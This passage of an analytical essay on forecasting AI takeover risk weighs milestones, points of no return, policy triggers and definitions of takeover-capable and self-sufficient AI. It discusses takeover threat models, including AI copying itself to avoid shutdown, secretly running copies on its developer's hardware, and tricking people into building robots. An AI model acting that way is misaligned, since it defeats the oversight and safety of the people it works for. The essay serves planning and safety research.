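| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 33% | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | Interviews | 38% | 1.59% |
| AI passes a Turing test set up for a well-known bet by 2030 | Popular | 43% | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | Popular | 53% | 0.14% |

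Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. Interview questions about events up to 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular ones. Those about later dates were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and people that this difference could easily be chance.

Some people can learn quite a lot from a milestone that is useless to others. In the last row of the table, for example, the milestone is human-level AI by 2040. The superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than not, so *m*(1 − *m*) was near its maximum. But on average its arrival would not have changed their forecast of extinction, so they would learn next to nothing from it. Four experts who were more worried about AI rated the same question, and their average score was 4.19%.

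One superforecaster's answers account for most of the 3.55% score in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers scored 25%, and without them the average for the question would have been about 0.5%.

This event resembles the dramatic milestone in the worked example, which did badly, but it accounts for much more of the risk. For this superforecaster, the chance that the event happens and extinction follows was 0.05% (0.5% times 10%), half of their total forecast of 0.1%, so the forecast would halve if the event didn't happen. In the worked example, only 3% of the takeover risk came from cases where the dramatic event happened. Rare events are therefore worth tracking when most routes to the outcome include them. The interviewers found that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely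 events anyway, and the question writers sometimes dropped conditions to make the events more likely.

The ninefold advantage is weaker evidence for interviews than it seems. The researchers chose many of their 13 questions because they had scored well in the first round, in some cases with the same superforecasters who rated them later. They chose the comparison questions for popularity. A fairer test of the interviews would have put a few dozen Metaculus questions through the same screening. The study does show that the most popular questions about AI gave these eight people very little information about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people often follow such questions for their own sake.

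Seven of the superforecasters also forecast the probability of extinction under all 16 combinations of four leading milestones. If all four happened, their average forecast would rise to 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level. Multiplying their average increases for the four separate milestones would have given a factor of over 1,000, which would take the probability above 100%. Adding up separate signals, as in CSET's method, similarly risks counting the same news several times.

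The main survey and this one were less than a year apart, and in that time two of the seven raised their forecasts of extinction about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Most of the milestones in the study would have changed the group's forecasts by less than that. When the questions begin to resolve in 2030, the researchers plan to check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the ultimate question both on its own and together with each of the four most informative milestones.

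### Milestones that might settle an argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for events that would bring people with opposite views closer together. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. The two groups argued on a private forum and in video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried specialist spent 31.

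The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, not because of the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

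Participants and staff suggested about 250 events, nearly all due by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if it hadn't happened by 2030. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

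A simple example helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they agree that a milestone has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, they move to 24% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, to 16% and 0.5%. The gap between them becomes either 22.5 or 15.5 points, which averages to 19, the same as before. This is true of any milestone whose probability they agree on, unless it would make the sceptic the more worried of the two. To narrow the gap in expectation, they have to disagree about the milestone's probability, so that the outcome surprises one of them. In the Institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, so near-term milestones could do little to settle that disagreement.

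The most informative events also differed between the two groups. The worried participants would learn most from news about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics would learn most from news about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities mattered little to either group's forecast of catastrophe, though people often bring them up in arguments about risk.

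Changing the ultimate question narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the worried group much more than any milestone did. When the question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median probability of a bad outcome from AI was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their dispute was apparently about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

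*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so a study's shared list of events may leave out some that matter in one person's account of how the outcome would come about. Each person could instead write down that account, and others could put their own probabilities into it. This takes more work, but it might reveal disagreements that a list of 33 events would miss.

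### What the score leaves out

A milestone that scores high for informativeness isn't necessarily useful. For both groups studied by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative events was their own peers changing their minds about AI risk by 2030. The peers would presumably have changed their minds because they saw something important. But an official who tracked this would be following opinions about AI rather than AI itself, and would learn what the peers had seen only after they did.

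The score also depends on the forecasters' estimate of *m*, which may be wrong. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters in that tournament had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. If a forecaster gives a milestone 10% when the right figure is 50%, *m*(1 − *m*) is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and the milestone looks much less informative than it is.

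The formula also leaves out decisions. The experts polled by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked making forecasts useful for action among the field's top priorities, and a milestone can be informative without changing what anyone does. Suppose a government would set up an emergency programme only if the chance of takeover reached 20%. The ordinary milestone in the worked example would move the forecast to 15% or 5%, so the government would do nothing either way. The dramatic milestone would move it to 60%, and the government would start the programme. The dramatic milestone is therefore the one for this government to watch, even though it has half the score. If the threshold were 12%, the ordinary milestone would matter too, because it could raise the forecast to 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues call unlikely events that would cause a large change of mind "red flags", and they deliberately left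 them out of their search.

The scores also don't account for lead time. An event that came the day before a takeover could be an almost perfect predictor and still leave no time to respond. The worried experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study found questions about 2050 to 2070 (average score 5.9%) much more informative than questions about 2030 (0.63%). Anyone who picked the highest-scoring questions from that list would be watching for events that might not come for decades, when it could be too late to do much about them.

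## Which date matters when the question is how long there is to act?

It may become too late to prevent an AI takeover years before any AI system holds power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He was addressing people who plan their careers around the day AI systems gain firm political control of the world. He thought they should plan instead around the *point of no return*, which he defined as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI ...". That day might come years before familiar milestones such as a doubling of world output within four years.

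In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The released systems might take years to conquer the world, but people could oppose them only with another unaligned system.

In another example, no single AI system is dangerous, but many weak, narrow ones spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They come to earn so much money that any attempt to slow them down meets overwhelming political opposition. People then wish they had done the safety research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

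In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Propaganda has made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI developers will take the risk seriously. The people who work on AI risk may also have split into factions, or become worse at finding the truth.

Kokotajlo drew support from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord put the chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact at one in six. He explained that "we should focus on the time of action", not the time of the disaster. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, the critical date would be the last day anyone could launch a mission to deflect it or people could start storing enough food. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens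 on that day, even if the asteroid is still years away.

### A last useful date for each kind of work

Ord's asteroid has more than one deadline, because the last day to launch a deflection mission may not be the last day to start storing food. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong made a similar point against Kokotajlo in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The reviewer imagined a 1 kg ball accelerating towards the ground at 9.8 metres per second squared, and asked when it becomes impossible to stop it from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what is used to stop it. If a net can absorb a momentum of up to X, the point of no return comes X/9.8 seconds after the ball starts to fall. A net that can absorb 49 units can stop the ball for the first five seconds, and doubling its strength extends that to ten. It would therefore be odd to use the point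 of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that he had defined the date relative to a "we", meaning a group that has some influence over the future and could lose most of it. The group still has no single date, because its members do different kinds of work. For each kind, the last useful starting date is the date by which the work must take effect minus the time it takes. The invented figures below assume that a company starts training the first AI system able to take over the world at the beginning of 2035 and finishes at the end of that year.

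| Work | Must take effect by | Time needed | Last useful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme on a new alignment method | Start of 2035 | 7 years | Start of 2028 |
| Career change into safety research, with two years of useful work | Start of 2035 | 5 years | Start of 2030 |
| Law that lets inspectors block the training | Start of 2035 | 4 years | Start of 2031 |
| Emergency order under an existing law | End of 2035 | 1 month | End of November 2035 |

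In January 2029, it would be too late to start the research programme, but someone could still change career or campaign for the law. If a forecaster were asked for "the" point of no return in this future, they could defend any date from 2028 to late 2035.

The events in Kokotajlo's examples would also prevent different kinds of work. Propaganda might make the law impossible to pass while research could continue. If rivals were about to release dangerous systems, there would be no time for a seven-year research programme, but an emergency order might still work if a government already had the power to issue one. If profitable AI strengthens the opposition every year, the law will also take longer to pass, so work on it would have to start earlier than the table shows.

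### If influence fades gradually

Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. The reviewer thought this was the more realistic picture and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. On that view, someone pessimistic about AI should think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to work on alignment. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count.

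This answer creates a new problem if the decline is steady. If a group loses 20% of its remaining influence every year, it will have less than half of today's influence after a little over three years, and less than a tenth after a little over ten. The date of the point of no return therefore depends on how much loss counts as "significant". If the group always measures from the present and uses one half as its threshold, the point of no return will always be about three years away.

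Influence can also return, since a law that looks hopeless in one parliament might pass easily in the next. The discussion of *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* includes the idea of a "soft" point of no return, when people could still turn AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do so. One commenter objected that this will comes and goes, so lacking it at one moment doesn't show that there is no return. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord similarly suggested that mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters.

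Despite these objections, Kokotajlo is right that anyone who plans around the day AI systems take power will allow too much time. But his point of no return is a poor milestone because nobody could tell at the time whether it had passed. Forecasting it also requires first answering narrower questions, such as when a dangerous system will exist, how quickly rivals will copy it and how long a law will take. It is simpler to use those answers to work out a deadline for each plan.

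### Ord's broad timelines

Ord's own threshold is closer to this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he uses the point at which AI is capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are that AI could take over if it were misaligned, that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose it because people would usually want their plans to produce results before that point, and plans that take longer are likely to be disrupted. He calls it transformative AI, although it is a lower bar than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

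Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a wide distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting powerful AI soon, and the distribution Ord quotes from him has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But it gives only a 28% chance of such AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

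A commenter on Ord's essay replied that his three sample thresholds are vague and differ a lot. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, and it is unclear how to tell permanently unemployable people from those who are merely unemployed. The essay supports this criticism, because it joins the examples with "or" while Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. Requiring both can make the date later than requiring either one, but not earlier.

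Ord accepted that the thresholds are vague and might be crossed at different times, but said he knew of no sharper definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI development. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. His answer is reasonable for an individual planning a career, but it wouldn't work for a government that had to act on the day AI crossed the threshold, because officials would need to agree that it had.

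### A project that takes five years

Ord uses his forecast to decide whether to write another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach enough readers. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrives, its expected value is about 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

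Whether this is enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose the book would be worth 100 units if it came in time, and a quicker project that takes one year would be worth 60. The table gives their expected values under Ord's forecast and the Kokotajlo forecast he quotes, counting from early 2026. The last two rows move the deadline to two years before the forecast event, in case the point of no return comes first. Ord gives no figure for seven years, so the table uses a linear interpolation between his 20% after five years and 50% after twelve.

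| Project and deadline | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project, deadline at the event | 54 to 60 | 54 |
| Book, deadline at the event | 80 | about 50 |
| Quick project, deadline two years earlier | 54 | 43 |
| Book, deadline two years earlier | about 71 | 37 |

Ord should write the book, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast should probably choose the quick project, although the difference is small. The earlier deadline lowers the book's value by about a tenth on Ord's forecast and by about a quarter on Kokotajlo's, so the gap between the point of no return and the forecast event matters more to people who expect the event soon. The two forecasts are for somewhat different events, so the comparison is rough.

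The table assumes that the book keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterward, which can't be quite right. It also ignores that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so direct work may do more good now. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for these considerations. In the July 2026 interview, he said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

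Ord wants different people to plan for different dates. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may put too little effort into slow projects such as founding research fields or rising through a civil service. One person can specialise in early or late arrival, as long as others cover the rest.

Some campaigners think paying so much attention to dates is a waste of time. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes to a forecast shouldn't affect what people do if they have a strong intervention, such as a campaign to pause AI development. It adds that a plan that depends on every small update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

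In 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, reported that his median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. If a project began in the spring of 2026 and had to be finished before the milestone, a one-year project would probably be in time on either forecast, and a five-year project would probably be late on either. The update matters only for projects of intermediate length, such as a three-year project, which would go from probably in time to probably too late.

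### Triggers for action

People who are unsure of the date can also agree in advance on a *trigger*, an observable event that will start a review or an action. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, so people who wait for that would have only the crudest responses left.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off if AI systems show they can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

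By October 2026, published measurements had not clearly shown that the software trigger had been met. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours, or about two working days. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a system might pass the several-week mark undetected.

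The research trigger has arguably been met, but only on a generous reading. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. With figures this far apart, an agency that had adopted this trigger would now be arguing about what "substantially automated" means. Both figures are self-reported and cover only Anthropic.

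Using AI capabilities to trigger security measures only works if inspectors have access to AI systems before companies release them. Using economic changes to trigger help for displaced workers also requires preparation, because governments may take years to build an unemployment scheme. Sarma and colleagues think support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

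### Too late or too often

A trigger comes too late if it leaves less time than people need to confirm it and respond. In the invented example, the law took four years. If officials also needed six months to agree that the trigger had occurred, it would have to occur by mid-2030, four and a half years before the dangerous training run. Full automation of AI research would come much too late to trigger such a law if Ryan Greenblatt is right that AI able to beat all humans on the job would probably follow within a year.

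Economic triggers can be later still. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. On these estimates, a security agency that waited until AI did half of knowledge-work jobs would have an even chance of starting at least ten years after the capability existed. A labour ministry that started when the capability arrived, and needed four years to set up retraining, would have somewhat more than a 25% chance of finishing too late, so it would have good reason to start earlier.

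An easily met trigger avoids some of these delays but causes false alarms. Suppose a dangerous system is close in 10 of 100 possible futures, and a government must choose between two triggers for an emergency programme. A sensitive trigger would go off in time in 9 of the 10 dangerous futures, but also in 36 of the 90 safe ones. A strict trigger would go off in time in only 5 of the dangerous futures, and in 2 of the safe ones. Four out of five alarms from the sensitive trigger would be false, but it would miss one dangerous future instead of five.

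The sensitive trigger would cause 34 more false alarms and prevent 4 more misses, so it is the better choice if missing a danger does more than 8.5 times as much harm as starting the programme unnecessarily. A possible AI takeover seems to meet that condition easily, but the harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. Repeated false alarms could also lead officials to ignore the next one. Ord similarly fears that if a widely publicised date passes without incident, people will dismiss everyone who took it seriously.

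Letting the sensitive trigger start a review instead of the emergency programme would reduce the cost. If a review cost a tenth as much as the programme, the sensitive trigger would be better even if missing a danger were no worse than running one unnecessary programme. This assumes that the review would lead to action in time when the danger was real.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and topped benchmarks meant to last for years, without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. They also think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Their caution about automatic action is sensible, but the lack of policy change so far is weak evidence against triggers, because governments had not generally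 agreed beforehand to do anything when AI passed those exams. If governments committed to hold a review within, say, 30 days of a milestone, officials could still decide that nothing needed to change, but they would have to decide while there was still time to act.

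## Which milestone best tracks the risk of an AI takeover?

The most direct milestone for takeover risk is the first AI system able to take over the world if it tried. Ryan Greenblatt counts a system as *takeover-capable AI* if it would have a better than 25% chance of success, supposing that it tried and that no other actor had powerful AI. Under his definition, the system could succeed by escaping from its developer and building a more powerful AI, under its control, that then takes over. It could also succeed by helping its developers seize power or by working with a foreign adversary of the United States.

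Assuming that nobody else has powerful AI simplifies the forecast. Otherwise the threshold would rise whenever defenders got better AI, and forecasters would have to predict the abilities of both sides. But someone who commented on the definition pointed out that a system may qualify mainly because of this assumption. A leading AI company that could count on never having a rival could take its time and develop far stronger systems. If its leaders wanted to rule the world, their chance of succeeding might already be above 25%. The definition includes AI that helps its developers seize power, so today's systems might already count as takeover-capable.

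The commenter suggested a simple fix, requiring that the AI systems themselves end up in power, even if people help them get there. This would clearly exclude current systems. It would also exclude a case Greenblatt had meant to include, in which a company's leaders stage a coup with the help of an obedient AI.

### Theft and loss of control

The commenter also proposed forecasting two narrower events: when it would become catastrophic for an adversary to steal an AI model, and when it would become catastrophic for a model to seek power with nobody controlling it.

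Theft of current AI models counts as catastrophic if it would at least double the probability of an AI-assisted takeover. To judge this, a forecaster compares two imagined futures. In both, AI companies immediately get good enough security to protect all their later models, but in one, thieves copy the current models first. Without the assumption that later models are protected, thieves who could steal this year's model could probably steal next year's too, which would make this year's theft seem to add little risk.

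For uncontrolled power-seeking, the two futures differ in when companies learn to judge which models are too dangerous to deploy. In one, they learn immediately and never again deploy a model that does more harm than good. In the other, they learn six months later. Uncontrolled power-seeking counts as catastrophic if this delay would at least double the risk.

A company deciding how well to guard its models could use these milestones more directly than a forecast of takeover-capable AI. But doubling is an awkward threshold. If a forecaster puts the risk at 10% without the theft, the theft counts as catastrophic only if they think it raises the risk to at least 20%. A forecaster who starts at 60% could never call the theft catastrophic, because no probability can reach 120%. A fixed increase of, say, five percentage points would avoid this problem, but forecasters would still be comparing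 two futures that nobody can observe.

Greenblatt had already rejected milestones of this kind because he found them even harder to think about. He instead defined an AI as takeover-capable once plausible interventions on human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI that is secretly running copies of itself on its developer's computers doesn't qualify if outsiders could still defeat it by forcing the developer to tighten security. An AI also qualifies if some group of people could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention.

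The commenter asked which plausible intervention could stop China if no other country were able to build powerful AI, since China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that a delay would count as success, but he didn't say how long it must be. A forecaster who requires a five-year delay will give an earlier date for takeover-capable AI than one who requires six months.

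The revised definition is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return and has some of the same faults. If a parliament gave inspectors the power to shut down data centres, more interventions would become plausible, and a takeover-capable AI might no longer meet the definition, even if the AI itself had not changed. Neither of Greenblatt's definitions shows when an attempt becomes likely, because an AI with a 5% chance of success might still try if it expected its developers to replace it next month.

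### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Ajeya Cotra considered a similar milestone, the point at which AI systems could take over if they all worked together, but found it too confusing. Forecasting self-sufficient AI doesn't require judging who would win a conflict. Her full definition of self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence requires that the AI systems, with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, be able to survive the death of every human and keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

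Even staying switched on would be hard for AI systems, because power stations, grids and buildings wear out, and the systems would need swarms of robots to maintain and eventually replace them. Making more copies of themselves might be easy at first, because they could improve their own software to fit more copies on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants for the finished chips.

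As the population grew, AI systems would have to find new energy sources and raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science far beyond what humans know. Eventually, the hardware might consist of microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, much as bacteria do.

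Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until the population reaches hard physical limits. She expects it to spread into space before reaching them, but people who think this is impossible can use the number of AI systems the Earth could support as the limit. This part of the definition seems stricter than her purpose requires. AI systems that could outlive humanity by 50 years before running out of some metal wouldn't count as self-sufficient, even though they might reasonably expect to solve the problem in that time.

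The milestone should track the risk that AI systems kill everyone. If they did so before they could manage without humans, Cotra writes, "they would be taking themselves down with us". RAND researchers identified a similar condition when they studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, they concluded that in each case an AI would need the ability to operate without human maintainers, as well as the aim of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

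This link sets an upper limit on forecasts of extinction. If AI systems that want to survive can't kill everyone until they are self-sufficient, the probability that they kill everyone by a given date can't exceed the probability of self-sufficient AI by that date. Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, so to be consistent he must also give this kind of extinction less than a 10% chance in that period. The limit doesn't apply to takeovers that leave people alive.

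### Why deployment counts

An AI system might be able to do every job in its own supply chain while people still built and repaired the power stations. If those people suddenly died, it might not be able to make enough robots in time to save the grid, although Cotra says it might find a creative solution. Her milestone therefore depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. She notes that it otherwise resembles a definition of AGI from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

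Cotra sees this dependence as an advantage, because a milestone that includes deployment will reveal important disagreements about how soon deployment will follow capability. She expects it to follow within a couple of years in the AI industry, because chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate as AI companies already do. If some suppliers were slow, AI companies could take over their part of the work. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then, which would make the newest ones quick to deploy.

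This milestone does reveal the disagreement, but, like transformative AI, it combines capability and deployment in one date. Lee wrote before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so his median of 50 years mostly reflects his doubts about robots and factories, which a reader couldn't tell from the date alone.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. The ten-year forecast means that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this crazy, and she thinks a good milestone should reveal disagreements that large.

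### Takeover without self-sufficiency

AI systems may not need to be self-sufficient to take control. Cotra accepts that they could hold firm power while people still did essential physical work. Human governments similarly rely on other people's work. No cabinet could run a country's mines and power stations by itself, but millions of people who hate their rulers still go to work because they need the money or fear the police.

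AI systems that already controlled the world could take as long as they liked to build robots. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that there would be "no hurry", because people who had lost control would probably never get it back. It was a reply to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, in which the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe. Both could be right, since the difficulty of killing everyone matters less to an AI that already controls the world and has centuries to prepare. Self-sufficient AI would then arrive after the takeover, too late to serve as a warning.

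AI systems could also become self-sufficient by tricking or forcing people to build what they need. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system does this partly in secret. Cotra argues that such a system would still be working towards self-sufficiency, so forecasters can work out what steps it would take and watch for them. She thought that a Claude model that tried to take over in the summer of 2026, for example, would try to become less dependent on humans. One sign might be an order for generators or robots that no employee could explain. Cotra also warns developers not to wait for a clearly self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

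A harder case for the milestone is an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. It might be following orders from someone who wants humanity dead, or it might value a result that would outlast it. Cotra's link between the milestone and extinction assumes that AI systems would avoid destroying themselves, which this one wouldn't. The RAND analysis partly resolves this problem. A pandemic would probably leave survivors in isolated places, and to find them, the AI would need to keep operating after most people had died. But it would have to last only until it had killed them, which is much easier than growing indefinitely. In the heating scenario, it might not need to last that long if it had already released enough gas.

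People also disagree about how much machinery an AI needs. Some writers on AI risk think a sufficiently capable AI could let the electric grid fail and then rebuild, perhaps starting with one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely operated robot, which would build more robots and scavenge more chips. If that is possible, such a system would already meet Cotra's definition, since it could go on making copies after everyone died. But the milestone would then hardly depend on deployment, and counting robots in factories would not detect it.

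Self-sufficient AI might also be unable to take over. Cotra's test removes all humans at once, but in a real conflict they would be alive and could bomb data centres or cut power lines. She thinks takeover would be trivial at a much later stage, when humans only get in the way of AI production and every country relies on a fully automated military. So self-sufficiency is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, and is more strongly connected to extinction.

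### Hands, repairs and scale

The 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee in *Asterisk* magazine was mostly about whether robots could replace people in mines, power stations and chip factories within a decade. Both accept that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their "brains", as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are a long way behind too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it requires precise force.

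Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that strengthens Lee's point. Brooks argues that AI learned to write from an enormous amount of text, but nobody has sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so the training data for touch may not exist. Others reply that robots can make up for weak touch with different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras are worse than eyes.

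*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, provides evidence for Cotra's view. It notes that better software has often compensated for crude hardware, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee also conceded in the debate that clumsy hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

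Lee cares more about cost and repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break within days, whereas a human body can work for decades. In 2020 he visited Starship, a company whose delivery robots carried lunches around George Mason University. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support staff and thin profit margins held it back.

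Repair matters because it affects how long robots last, and so how many are at work at once. In a hypothetical case where factories made 10 million humanoid robots a year, there would eventually be 100 million at work if each lasted ten years, but never more than about 190,000 if each lasted a week. A graph of robot production could look the same in both cases.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots with good bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth would be fairly predictable, but said repairability wouldn't be. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They consider this growth "probably anomalous" because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. This supports Lee's view that the trend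 in useful robots hasn't really begun.

Once useful robots exist, production could grow quickly. Denain and Rivière imagine demand soaring at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They think companies could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and a robot with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers.

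If output reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would have made 100 million humanoids by about the middle of 2035 and a billion by late 2038, some 8 and 11 years after demand took off. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to that many robots would take 10 to 20 years, which is only somewhat slower than this calculation. He and Cotra seem to disagree much more about when a good, durable prototype will exist. Denain and Rivière can't settle that, since they start by assuming capable robots. They also leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production later on.

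### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. It might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs.

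Cotra answers that companies could make money by automating those workers' jobs, so they would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge. She points out that the incentive to automate is strong because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of them. She adds that AI systems might become good enough at learning to work out the rest of the knowledge from textbooks and experiments, badly at first and then better. Lee replies that factories have probably automated most of the routine work already. He thinks the remaining workers are there because machines sometimes break, and that their expertise is what is scarce.

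Collier also argued that even if automating a chip factory were profitable, the factory depends on thousands of parts and materials whose makers may have much less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She compares physical work to mental work, where programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess one by one. Later, training on very broad data produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that someone can collect similarly broad data about physical work, and Brooks doubts this is possible for touch.

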